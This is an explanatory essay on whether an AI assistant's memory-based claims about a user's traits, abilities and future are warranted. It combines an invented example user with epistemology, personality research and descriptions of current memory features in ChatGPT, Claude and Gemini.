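# How reliable are an AI assistant's judgments about a user it remembers?

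## What does an assistant remember, and what does it claim about its user?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that write by continuing the text they are given. On its own, such a model retains nothing from earlier conversations. Since 2024 the companies have added memory, which carries saved notes, summaries or retrieved passages from earlier conversations into new ones, so that people don't have to explain their job or their diet every time. An assistant with memory can also describe its user, and people ask it to. It may tell them that they are disciplined, or anxious, or good at mathematics. A user profile is the set of statements about a person that the system has stored or could rebuild from memory. How much to trust a statement in the profile depends on what kind of statement it is and how the system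 arrived at it.

### Five claims about one user

Ruth, an invented user, told her assistant in March that she was a nurse on nights and would start a part-time statistics course in September. Between April and July she asked three times for help making a message to a colleague less blunt. In October she pasted in a correct derivation of the variance of a binomial distribution and asked whether it was right. In November she mentioned that she had spent two weeks putting off a call to her landlord about the boiler. Now she asks the assistant what she is like, and it makes five claims about her.

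| Claim | Kind | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "You work nights as a nurse." | Stated fact | Ruth has moved to days, or has left nursing |
| "You often ask me to soften your messages." | Summary of behaviour | Three requests in eight months are too few for "often" |
| "You're afraid of conflict." | Trait | She raises disagreements with her manager, her sister and her friends as readily as most people do |
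| "You have a gift for mathematics." | Ability | On new problems, without help, she does no better than others with the same schooling |
| "You'll pass your statistics exam in January." | Prediction | She fails |

The first is a grounded claim, meaning it restates what the user said. It can still be false, because people change jobs and sometimes say untrue things. Anyone with the chat log can check the second, though they may disagree about what counts as "often".

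The log was enough for the first two claims, but it isn't enough for the third. A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, so the claim covers Ruth's dealings with everyone she knows, nearly all of which the assistant never saw. Because most people dislike quarrels, the claim also implies that Ruth dislikes them more than most. The claim about mathematics also compares her with other people, and it is harder to support because a correct derivation may have come from a textbook. On the evidence given here, both claims are over-inferences, meaning that Ruth's own words don't support them, though either might be true.

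The exam result in January will show whether the prediction was right. If the assistant had written "you'll probably pass", a single fail would not refute it, and judging the assistant would require many such predictions.

### How to measure whether claims are right

Testing many claims at once requires a criterion, a measure that each judgment has to match, such as a questionnaire, friends' ratings or later behaviour. For traits, psychologists mostly use the Big Five, a model that scores each person on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Somebody who keeps lists and hands work in early, for example, would score high on conscientiousness. "Afraid of conflict" would probably show up as high agreeableness, high neuroticism or some of each, so a tester has to decide how to translate it into these traits before scoring it.

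Correlation, written r, measures how closely two measures rise and fall together, from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. It is calculated by converting each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its average, multiplying each person's two scores, and averaging the products. If an assistant's ratings of users' extraversion correlate at 0.3 with ratings by their friends, the assistant's ratings account for 0.3 squared, or 9%, of the variance in the friends' ratings. Correlation does not depend on the overall level of the ratings, so an assistant that rated every user one point too high on neuroticism would have the same r as one without that error.

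The base rate of an attribute is how common it is in the relevant population. If 80% of the students on Ruth's course pass, an assistant that predicts a pass for every student will be right 80% of the time without using any information about individual students.

Precision and recall work well for scoring lists of claims. Suppose a reference record holds 20 facts about Ruth, and the assistant makes 10 claims, 8 of which are in the record. Its precision is 8 out of 10 and its recall is 8 out of 20. Both figures depend on the record, so a true claim missing from it counts as a mistake.

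An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. For example, about 70 of every 100 claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. If 80% of the students on a course pass, an assistant that gives every student an 80% chance of passing is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish Ruth from any other student.

### From conversation to claim

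Suppose Ruth wrote in a message in the spring, "Can you make this less blunt? I don't want a row with Dawn, she's had a rotten month." Five steps lead from that message to the claim "You're afraid of conflict."

The system first selects what to remember, and most of what people type is not stored separately. Memory does not keep every detail of every conversation, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. In ChatGPT's saved-memory design, the model decides during a chat to call a small program that stores a note. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,050 such notes in data donated by users, tracing the steps from the user's message to the model's call and the stored note. One of the notes, that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions", is already a judgment of character, made before anyone has asked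 for one.

Next, the assistant might compress Ruth's message into the note "User prefers to avoid conflict with colleagues." The note leaves out Dawn's rotten month, and so loses the most likely explanation, that Ruth was being kind. It also adds that Ruth has a general preference and that it applies to more than one colleague, neither of which she wrote.

Material about other people is especially easy to mistake for material about the user at this point. Google's Gemini can draw on a user's email and photos as well as on chats. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), the company's announcement of that feature, gave the example of a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. The system may conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent is there for a son who plays. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a longer account from Google, described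 a receipt for heavy metal tickets bought as a present for a brother.

The stored note can then go out of date as the person's life changes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about a redesign of ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party "for next Saturday", which is wrong by Sunday. OpenAI also conceded, in a passage quoted by the technology site Thurrott, that saved memories could contradict one another. Google's list of known faults includes the assistant suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left.

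When Ruth asks her question, the system retrieves some of what it has stored and places it in the context, the text the model reads before it answers. It always has to leave something out. Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Venkatachary wrote that a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Suppose that in August Ruth had asked about employment law and, while doing so, described an argument she had picked with her ward manager over the rota. That is good evidence that she doesn't fear conflict, but a search for passages about her personality could easily miss it because the conversation appeared to be about the law.

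Retrieval can also bring back too much about one topic. Google's engineers call this "tunnel vision" and give the example of a user who likes coffee shops, asks for help planning a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee.

Last, the model words the claim, and "Prefers to avoid conflict with colleagues" becomes "You're afraid of conflict". This step adds the idea of fear and produces the sentence Ruth sees. The model that wrote it may have had only the note, in which case it would have had no information about Dawn. A better model might have written a more careful sentence, but the evidence was lost at an earlier step and could be recovered only by returning to the original conversation.

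### The horoscope and the dossier

In October 2024, many people were asking ChatGPT to tell them one thing they might not know about themselves, and posting the answers as deep insights. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, tried it in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (2024). He usually kept the memory feature off, so ChatGPT had only four notes about him: he programmed in Python on a Mac, he gave talks and consulted, he had some open-source projects, and he was setting up a test version of a website. From these, ChatGPT wrote a paragraph about his blend of efficiency and creativity, and credited him with a natural ability to make tools "both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful".

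Of the five kinds of claim, the notes held stated facts, while the answer was a judgment of ability. Nothing in memory was evidence of how good the tools were. Willison attributed the answer's appeal to the Barnum effect, people's readiness to accept a vague, general description as an accurate portrait of themselves. He also objected that the trend misled people about how the product worked. ChatGPT at that time could use only the current conversation, its few saved notes and any standing instructions from the user, and it had not been studying users in the background. After pushback, he conceded that someone with more saved notes and more revealing chats might get a better-grounded answer, and he advised people to read their stored notes before asking.

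Six months later, the picture he had called false had become more accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, described a prompt that made ChatGPT print the summary it now added to every new conversation. His summary was many paragraphs long and covered his database work, his habit of double-checking figures, his cooking and his home town of Half Moon Bay, California, often with the months in which each subject had come up. It also included usage statistics, such as the share of his recent messages rated "good interaction quality" (25%) and bad (7%).

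The horoscope objection does not apply to this document, which includes details as specific as prickly pear syrup. Willison admitted that the system had shown "quite good taste" in what it kept, and his complaint was now about control. When he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a Half Moon Bay sign because he had once mentioned the place.

But some of the profile's specific entries rested on weak evidence. One called him "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", based on conversations about migration and local wildlife, pelican jokes, and fictional pelican scenarios. Another credited him with "strong technical expertise in software development". This is surely right, and anyone could confirm it from his published work, but the profile based it on the subjects he asked about.

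By the end of 2025, users no longer needed a clever prompt to get a summary of themselves. *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (Blashki, 2026), a doctor's account, describes a year-end summary from ChatGPT that covered 909 conversations and identified three recurring themes, including creative time with family. Blashki found the summary accurate but was troubled at having accepted it "without question". A list of themes only summarises behaviour, so users can check it against their conversation logs.

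Both of Willison's posts describe versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced.

### Memory products in late 2026

ChatGPT now builds most of its memory in the background, through a process OpenAI calls "dreaming". Software reviews many past conversations and combines them into a current description of the user, which it updates over time. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a note that the trip took place. Depending on the user's plan and region, the software can also draw on saved notes, standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Where available, users can switch back to the older list of separate notes.

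A summary page shows the user highlights of what ChatGPT remembers and lets the user correct them. OpenAI says the page may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. A "Sources" list may appear under an answer, but it may also omit things that shaped the answer. The "Don't mention this again" button reduces later references to a subject but deletes nothing. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember health and similar matters unless the user asks.

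Claude's memory is a set of short topic files, which it updates during a chat. Anthropic announced this design in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, and promised that users can read, edit or delete every file. Enterprise plans still have an older version, which rewrites one summary of the whole chat history every 24 hours. By default Claude stores nothing on subjects such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores some items, such as criminal history and immigration status. In its help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Anthropic lists the user's role, projects and "working style" as typical contents, the last of which is close to a trait. Paying users can also have Claude search their old chats, which brings in material from outside the topic files, with links to the conversations it came from.

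Google began rolling out a comparable page for Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that the page sorts what Gemini remembers into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and lets users edit or remove entries and view a history of changes. Officially it is for adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge also found it working on a free account abroad. Users choose separately whether to connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and these connections are off by default. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the content that Gemini generates, so by Google's own account, Gemini produces some of the information the company holds about users.

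Deleting a remembered detail is awkward in all three. To remove one that came from a connected app, a Gemini user has to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, according to Google's help page from the feature's launch. In Claude, and with ChatGPT's saved notes, the note remains after the user deletes the conversation it came from. If Ruth deleted the chat about Dawn, the line about avoiding conflict could remain, and she would have nothing left to check it against.

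The editing pages also cover only what the system has stored. Ruth could find and delete "prefers to avoid conflict with colleagues", but she might not find "afraid of conflict", because the model composed those words when she asked. The tests that OpenAI describes for its new memory don't cover statements like "afraid of conflict" either. They measure whether ChatGPT recalls facts such as which camera a user owns, respects preferences such as a vegetarian diet, and accounts for the passage of time, so an assistant could do well on all of them and still be wrong about Ruth's temperament.

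## What would entitle an assistant to make such a claim?

Suppose Ruth's assistant tells her "You avoid conflict", and she does. The assistant might still not have been entitled to say so, because a claim can be true by luck. Warrant is what a claim needs, beyond being true, for the speaker to be entitled to make it. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have mostly asked what entitles people to their beliefs, and they call a belief that meets the standard justified. Most of what they wrote applies to an assistant if its stored notes and the sentences it writes take the place of beliefs, though it is doubtful whether an assistant believes anything.

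The evidence about Ruth is thin and mixed. She asked three times to have a message softened, put off a call to her landlord for two weeks, and picked an argument with her ward manager.

### A process that usually gets it right

Goldman (1979) argues in *What Is Justified Belief?* for a view known as reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception and memory normally qualify, while guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation do not. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman set no exact threshold for how reliable it must be.

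Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, because beliefs formed from distant glimpses are wrong more often. Goldman made the same point about samples, that conclusions from a narrow or biased sample are more often mistaken than conclusions from a varied one. Ruth's chats are a biased sample of her dealings with people, because she asks for help only with the messages that worry her.

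Memory and reasoning need a separate standard, because memory can preserve a false belief perfectly and good reasoning from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. So Goldman required them to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of their outputs are true when their inputs are true. The inputs must also be justified, and so must any earlier beliefs they came from. A model that reads the note "User prefers to avoid conflict with colleagues" and writes "You avoid conflict" stays close to the note. But if the note was a hasty generalisation from the message about Dawn, the claim is no better justified than the note. Goldman considered a weaker view on which only the last stage has to be sound, and thought it too weak for knowledge.

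He also conceded in a note that a string of fairly reliable processes can be very unreliable taken together. Five steps lead from Ruth's message to the claim about her. If each step preserves the truth nine times in ten, and the errors are independent and never cancel out, the claim will be right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

### Reliable at what?

Every belief comes from a process that belongs to many types, some more reliable than others. Goldman saw this difficulty, now called the generality problem, and left it open. Conee and Feldman (1998) argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that it defeats reliabilism. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. Smith's process belongs to the types "using eyesight", "judging a tree by the shape of its leaves" and "identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction". The last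 type is usually unreliable, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. Until reliabilists specify which type matters, their theory doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

The reliability of an assistant's claim depends on which other claims it is grouped with. Suppose a company checks 1,000 statements that its assistant has made about users. It finds that 95% of the 900 statements about jobs and hobbies are true, but only 40% of the 100 about motives and character. The process that produced "You avoid conflict" is then 89.5% reliable if all the statements are counted, and 40% reliable if only those about motives and character are.

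The company could divide the cases further. Suppose 20 of the claims about character rest on ten or more separate episodes, and 16 of those are true. The other 80 rest on fewer episodes, and 24 of those are true. The claim about Ruth is one of the 80, so it now comes from a process that is 30% reliable. If the company keeps dividing until only the claim about Ruth is left, the process is either 100% or 0% reliable, depending on whether she avoids conflict.

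Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It has to pick out the relevant type by a general principle, it has to give plausible results, and it must not bring in a rival theory by the back door, for example by sorting beliefs into those with adequate evidence and those without. They found no candidate that met all three:

- Everyday categories are too broad. A quick glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the yard but not how many leaves it has.
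- Sorting beliefs by how general they are fails too, because people who recognise a giraffe at once may still mistake a crocodile for an alligator.
- Scientific classification doesn't pick out a single type, since one act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and several other things.
- Context sometimes helps, as when a driver has just listed three ways of starting an old car. But people who say that Smith knows about the maple usually have no particular process in mind.

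They called the prospects "worse than bleak". Bishop replied that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the problem, since anyone who defends a belief by citing a track record has to choose which record to cite. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, answered that the original problem affects only reliabilism and a few closely related theories.

Whoever is right, people who test assistants have to choose a class of claims and defend the choice. A reasonable rule is to use the narrowest class with enough checked cases to give a stable estimate of accuracy. That rule is a convenience and would not satisfy Conee and Feldman, but it rules out using an assistant's average accuracy across everything in memory as evidence of its accuracy about motives. Sorting claims by subject is only a start, because some motives are easy to identify, as when a user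 writes "I quit because of the commute."

### What the assistant has to go on

Feldman and Conee (1985) held in *Evidentialism* that the justified attitude to a claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment, is the one that fits the evidence a person has at the time. For example, nobody has any reason to think that the number of ducks in the world is even rather than odd, so everyone should suspend judgment about it.

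Ruth's three requests are what we would expect from someone who avoids conflict, but also from a kind person, or from someone who argues freely face to face and is careful in writing. She may have delayed the phone call because she dislikes quarrels, or because she was tired after a run of night shifts. On this evidence, the assistant should come close to suspending judgment, perhaps leaning slightly towards the claim that she avoids conflict.

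An assistant must base its claim on good evidence, not merely have that evidence. Feldman and Conee discuss Alfred, who has a sound argument for a conclusion but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence. They call such a belief justified but not well-founded. A language model's claim may have the same fault. If the model would write "You avoid conflict" about almost anyone, because the phrase is common in descriptions of people, the claim is not well-founded even when memory holds fifty good examples. A tester could remove the examples and ask again to see whether the model still makes the claim.

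A well-founded belief must also be supported by all the evidence the person has. The argument with the ward manager is therefore important, but it is unclear whether the assistant "has" a chat that its search failed to find. Feldman and Conee hold that a belief can remain justified despite contrary evidence that the person never took in. Their example is a young physicist who is too busy admiring his own paper to notice a colleague raising a devastating objection to his theory.

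Goldman's amended theory is stricter about evidence the believer already has. It adds the condition that no reliable process the believer could and should have used would have removed the belief. He was thinking of recalling earlier evidence, not gathering new evidence. On that view, an assistant that can search Ruth's old chats for disagreements should do so before describing her character, but it would not have to interview her.

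The two theories disagree most sharply about a clairvoyant, an example Feldman and Conee take from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. The clairvoyant believes, through a reliable power, that the President is in New York, but has no evidence of having that power. The belief is justified under the simplest form of reliabilism, but Feldman and Conee judge it ill-founded. They argue that eyesight is different because people have a great deal of evidence that it works, including what adults told them in childhood.

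A model that judged character correctly from word choice nine times in ten, without anyone having checked, would be like the clairvoyant, who is reliable but has no evidence of it. Feldman and Conee's view that justification depends on evidence seems the better one for users, because without a record of checked judgments Ruth could not tell whether the model was reliable or no more accurate than a horoscope.

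### Evidence that takes warrant away

Nearly everything an assistant could infer about a person is open to revision. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, and they call the information that overturns it a defeater. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds. Suppose someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not. His statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that the conclusion is false. Then Simon, who is trustworthy, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason for believing Herbert without giving any reason to think that all swans are white.

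Ruth's argument with her manager is evidence against "You avoid conflict", but it isn't conclusive, since people who avoid most conflicts still have some. Dawn's rotten month undercuts the claim by explaining Ruth's request without assuming that she dislikes rows in general, though it doesn't show that she enjoys them. When a summary drops that detail, the assistant loses a reason to doubt the claim, which then looks better supported than it is.

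Facts about the software can also undercut a claim. Google has acknowledged that Gemini may mistake a parent who attends a son's golf games for a golfer, which is a reason to distrust any profile entry that could have arisen in the same way. Even a reliabilist needs a rule for such cases. Goldman imagines a man, Jones, whose parents tell him a false but convincing story that his memories of being seven are the product of amnesia. Jones is no longer justified in relying on those memories, even though they are accurate.

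Defeaters can themselves be defeated. In Pollock's example, Simon's remark restores the conclusion about white swans. If Ruth later mentioned that the argument with her manager was a role-play on a training course, "You avoid conflict" would regain the little support it had before. When two equally good arguments lead to conflicting conclusions and nothing breaks the tie, Pollock advises believing neither. If an assistant has one note that Ruth avoids conflict and another, equally well supported, that she confronts people directly, it should not pick whichever one it happens to retrieve.

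Whether an assistant is entitled to make a claim about a user also depends on how old its information is. Pollock held that people have to assume, until they learn otherwise, that what was true a short while ago is still true. If they didn't, they could compare two clocks only by looking at both at once. The assumption is safer for a home town than for a mood, so if a note doesn't record when Ruth said something, the assistant can't judge how far to trust it.

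### Saying it to Ruth

A person may be justified in believing something without being entitled to assert it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that one must assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for this rule, much of which comes from ordinary conversation. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true. People answer assertions with "How do you know?", and a speaker can't dismiss the question by replying "I never said I knew." *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017) points out that, on Williamson's account, an assertion can be unwarranted even when the speaker has excellent evidence for it.

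Many philosophers think this asks too much, and have proposed other rules:

- Matthew Weiner requires only that the assertion be true. A lucky guess about Ruth would then pass, though Weiner appeals to general principles of conversation to explain what is wrong with some true assertions.
- Jennifer Lackey requires that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe, whether or not the speaker believes it. This version suits software best, since it leaves open whether an assistant has beliefs at all.
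- Mikkel Gerken requires, for a central type of assertion, that the speaker be able to give reasons. An assistant that composed "You avoid conflict" from a one-line note, with the original chat deleted, would have little to offer.
- Sanford Goldberg lets the standard vary with what the people in the conversation can reasonably expect of one another. It would be lower in a party game than when Ruth is deciding whether to apply for a job as a ward manager.

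The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker who retreats to "I think" or "probably" has given up the original assertion. The weaker claim that replaces it still needs support. "You probably avoid conflict" implies that the claim is more likely true than false, and Ruth's chats hardly show even that. "You asked me three times to soften a message" needs no hedge, because all three requests are in the log. A question such as "Do you tend to avoid arguments, or was that about Dawn?" asserts very little, though it can still suggest the idea to the user.

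### "People who write like you are usually anxious"

An assistant can also reason about Ruth from data on other people. If 70% of people whose messages resemble hers score as anxious on a questionnaire, is the assistant entitled to tell her, "You are anxious"?

The 70% figure gives the assistant some support for a claim about Ruth. Pollock accepts an inference he calls the statistical syllogism, in which we know that this is an A and that an A is very likely to be a B, and conclude that this is a B unless there is reason to think otherwise. Seventy per cent may not be high enough, and it would be no evidence about Ruth in particular if 70% of all users were anxious. A higher figure would not remove a further difficulty, which Pollock illustrates with a fair lottery of a million tickets. The same reasoning leads to the conclusion that each ticket will lose, yet one must win. He therefore advises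 concluding only that each ticket is very unlikely to win. An assistant that told 1,000 people like Ruth that they were anxious would similarly know that it was wrong about some 300 of them.

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) describes a legal version of this problem. A driver, Mrs. Smith, swerves at night to avoid a weaving cab and crashes into a parked car. She cannot see the cab's colour, but 60% of the cabs in town that night belong to the Red Cab company. The probability that a Red Cab caused the accident is 0.6, and a civil court requires only "more probable than not", yet most people are uneasy about making the company pay. Thomson suggests that this is because the evidence lacks a causal link to the fact at issue. Testimony from a witness who saw a red cab would have that link, because the cab's being red would explain what the witness saw. Evidence that Red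 Cab's drivers had a drunken party earlier that evening would also have it, because the party would help to explain the accident.

By this standard, Ruth's writing style is evidence about her in particular if anxiety makes people apologise and qualify, and she does so because she is anxious. It isn't if her hospital trained its staff to write that way. Thomson stresses that statistics can have the right causal link, as when the make-up of a workforce suggests that an employer discriminates. The standard therefore allows some statistical evidence, but the 70% figure alone doesn't show why Ruth writes as she does.

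*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) offers a test that does not depend on causes. It calls a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. The paper compares two kinds of evidence that a company's bus did some damage: an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time, and the fact that the company runs 70% of the buses. Both give the same probability, but if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, while the company's market share would have been the same. If the assistant called Ruth anxious only because she is a night nurse, it would have done so even if she had been calm, so its judgment was not sensitive.

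Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give this. *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019) defends the test against Michael Pardo, who prefers a condition called safety, which requires roughly that the belief could not easily have been false. Ross observes that eyewitness evidence can also look statistical if you count how often comparable witnesses are wrong, and that the literature has no clear account of what makes evidence statistical.

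Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value knowledge for its own sake. If they were choosing a legal system for their children, they would take the one that convicts fewer innocent people over the one with better epistemological credentials. They consider the opposite preference a kind of fetishism, and *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* repeats that charge. They instead defend the law's suspicion of statistics by pointing to the incentives it creates.

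They also accept that statistics can justify action, such as avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record. An assistant could likewise use the 70% figure to choose a gentler tone with Ruth, or tell her the figure if it is sound and she wants it, without claiming that she is anxious.

### Can a belief wrong the person it is about?

Some philosophers raise a further objection to judging a person in this way. Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* begins with a conference dinner where a diner mistakes a guest returning from the restroom for a waiter and asks where his water is. Even if the diner's guess was likely to be right, the guest may feel wronged by what the diner thought as well as by what he said.

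Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, separates two ideas that such cases suggest. Doxastic wronging is the idea that a belief can wrong someone, because what people believe about one another is part of their relationship. Moral encroachment is the idea that morality affects whether a belief is justified. In the form that critics of moral encroachment find most plausible, a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher. Evidence of the same quality might then justify "You like crosswords" but not "You're anxious", if the second claim could reach an employer or lead the assistant to talk Ruth out of a fair complaint.

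Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, explain why it is hard to see how a belief could wrong anyone. Moral considerations have no bearing on whether a belief is true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for or against holding it. And if the evidence already counts against the belief, they seem to add nothing. Marušić and White look for an answer in the work of P. F. Strawson, who contrasted relating to someone as a person with treating them as a thing to manage or predict. An assistant that tells a user "People who write like you are usually anxious" sounds like it is treating the user as a thing to predict.

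*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the idea that a belief can wrong someone. People who commit a fallacy have reasoned badly, but typically they have wronged nobody and owe no apology. Evidentialists have a related reply to moral encroachment. Feldman and Conee describe Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing someone else but would be better off not believing it. They argue that she has a practical reason to avoid the belief, but that the evidence still justifies it.

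Critics also ask why degrees of confidence cannot wrong people if beliefs can. Being 90% sure that a guest is a waiter seems little better than believing it. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) answers that forming a belief closes an inquiry, while adjusting one's confidence leaves it open. Software designers could use that distinction whether or not the philosophy is right. A note that records three requests, their dates and the reason Ruth gave leaves open whether she avoids conflict, while one that only reads "avoids conflict" gives no reason to check further.

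The dispute matters less for assistants than it first appears. It is unclear whether a program has the kind of relationship with Ruth that Basu describes. But telling Ruth that she avoids conflict, or telling someone else that she does, is an action toward her, and even those who deny that beliefs can wrong people accept that actions can.

### Shared tests and different verdicts

Most of these accounts lead to similar questions about a statement in a user profile. How often are claims of this kind true when someone checks? Does the evidence come from enough of the person's life, and would it have been different if the claim were false? Does memory contain anything that contradicts the claim or explains the evidence another way? Telling Ruth "You avoid conflict" on the evidence described above does badly on all of these questions. It would be acceptable only under the rule that an assertion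 just has to be true, and only if she does avoid conflict.

The accounts diverge when a claim passes some of the tests and fails others.

| Situation | Warranted on | Not warranted on |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's judgments of this kind are usually true, but nobody has checked | Simple reliabilism | Evidentialism |
| A note rested on good evidence, which Ruth has since deleted | Reliabilism | Evidentialism, unless the assistant has evidence that its notes are accurate |
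| The retrieved evidence is good, but chats that the search missed outweigh it | Evidentialism, if only retrieved text counts as evidence | Reliabilism with the "could and should" condition |
| Nearly everyone in Ruth's group avoids conflict, and the assistant knows nothing else about her | Reliabilism, if the share is high enough | The knowledge norm, if knowledge requires sensitivity |
| The evidence would be enough for a harmless claim, but this one could hurt her | Evidentialism | Moral encroachment |

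Good measurements of how often assistants judge character correctly would largely settle the first two disagreements, because a known track record is itself evidence. The last two would remain, since an assistant could be right about 95 users in 100 and still have no evidence about Ruth except what other people are like.

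## How accurately can character be judged from conversation?

Measuring the accuracy of character judgments requires deciding what makes one correct. Suppose Ruth agrees with "I avoid arguments" on a questionnaire, and her sister, answering the same questionnaire about Ruth, disagrees. Over the next month Ruth has four arguments at work. If an assistant says she avoids conflict, its judgment matches Ruth's answer but not her sister's. The four arguments don't settle the question, because that may be many or few for an understaffed ward.

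### Self-ratings, friends' ratings and behaviour

On the whole, people describe themselves about as kindly as others describe them. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) covering 33,033 people, found that average self-ratings on the Big Five were almost the same as average ratings by people who knew them, with a gap of 0.038 standard deviations. But the averages can match even when individuals and the people who know them disagree. If Ruth rates herself a point lower than her sister rates her, and Dawn rates herself a point higher than her sister rates her, the two averages are equal.

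Who judges a person most accurately depends on the trait. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) collected ratings of 165 people from themselves, their friends and strangers, and compared them with how the people behaved in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own neuroticism, since others can't see much of their worrying. Friends were better judges of intellect, where self-regard can bias people's ratings of themselves. For extraversion, there was little difference between the judges. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire wrote that some people rated their own intelligence and looks too high and others too low, with almost no relation to the facts. Their close friends and relatives rated everyone generously but still gave the most intelligent people the highest ratings.

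Acquaintances also predict behaviour well. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues in which close acquaintances predicted how assertive or talkative someone would be in the laboratory better than the person did. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl studied everyday behaviour with a wearable device that recorded snippets of sound through the day. Friends and relatives predicted people's daily behaviour about as well as the people themselves did.

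Nearly every test of a language model's personality judgments uses self-report as its criterion, because questionnaires are cheap. Self-report is a reasonable criterion for neuroticism, but less so for traits on which people flatter or underrate themselves. If a model's rating of one of those traits differs from the questionnaire's, the model may be right. Agreement can also be misleading. If Ruth types "I'm such a worrier" in a chat, she will probably tick the matching box on a questionnaire, and a model that repeats her remark will score well for recovering her opinion of herself, even if people who know her might disagree with it.

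### Situations and averages

The psychologist Walter Mischel raised a more basic doubt in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He reviewed decades of research and concluded that behaviour in one situation only weakly predicted behaviour in another, with correlations seldom above 0.3. A child who cheated on a school test might well be honest in a game. This work gave rise to situationism, the view that what people do depends mostly on their circumstances. A situationist would say that Ruth is gentle with colleagues having a bad month and firm with managers about rotas, and that there is no general fact about whether she avoids conflict.

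William Fleeson accepted much of the evidence in a 2001 reply. He had people report several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they were behaving at that moment. Nearly everyone was outgoing at some times and withdrawn at others, so a single moment revealed little. But each person's average hardly changed from one week to the next, and the averages differed from person to person.

Both findings follow from simple arithmetic. If Ruth's behaviour on any two occasions correlates at *r* across people, the average of *n* occasions correlates with the average of another *n* at

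*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If a person's behavior on one occasion correlates with their behavior on another at 0.2, averages over two separate sets of five occasions correlate at 0.56, and averages over two sets of 20 correlate at 0.83. Fleeson defines a trait in terms of a person's average behavior, which a judge needs many occasions to estimate.

The formula assumes that both sets of occasions come from the same pool. Twenty of Ruth's chats give a good estimate of what she is like in chats, but adding more won't correct the bias toward messages that worry her. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later described a kind of consistency that averages don't show. Children at a summer camp had stable if-then patterns. One child became aggressive when other children teased him, another when adults told him off. A chat log supports a claim of this kind, such as "You soften messages to colleagues who are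 struggling", much better than it supports "You're afraid of conflict".

### How well do people judge each other?

David Funder's realistic accuracy model (1995) sets out four conditions that have to hold before anyone can judge a trait correctly. For Ruth and conflict they are these:

- **Relevance.** She has to do something that depends on how she handles conflict. Deriving the variance of a binomial distribution doesn't.
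- **Availability.** The judge has to be in a position to observe it. Her assistant wasn't on the ward when she argued with her manager, and has only her own mention of it.
- **Detection.** The judge has to notice it. A search of her chats that misses the argument fails here.
- **Utilisation.** The judge has to interpret it correctly, and see that her kindness to Dawn isn't fear.

Funder's model of accurate judgment multiplies four factors: whether the person does something relevant to the trait, whether the judge can observe it, whether the judge notices it, and whether the judge interprets it correctly. If any one is zero, the judgment can be right only by luck. A more capable language model will be better at noticing and interpreting, but it can't use behaviour that never appeared in the chat.

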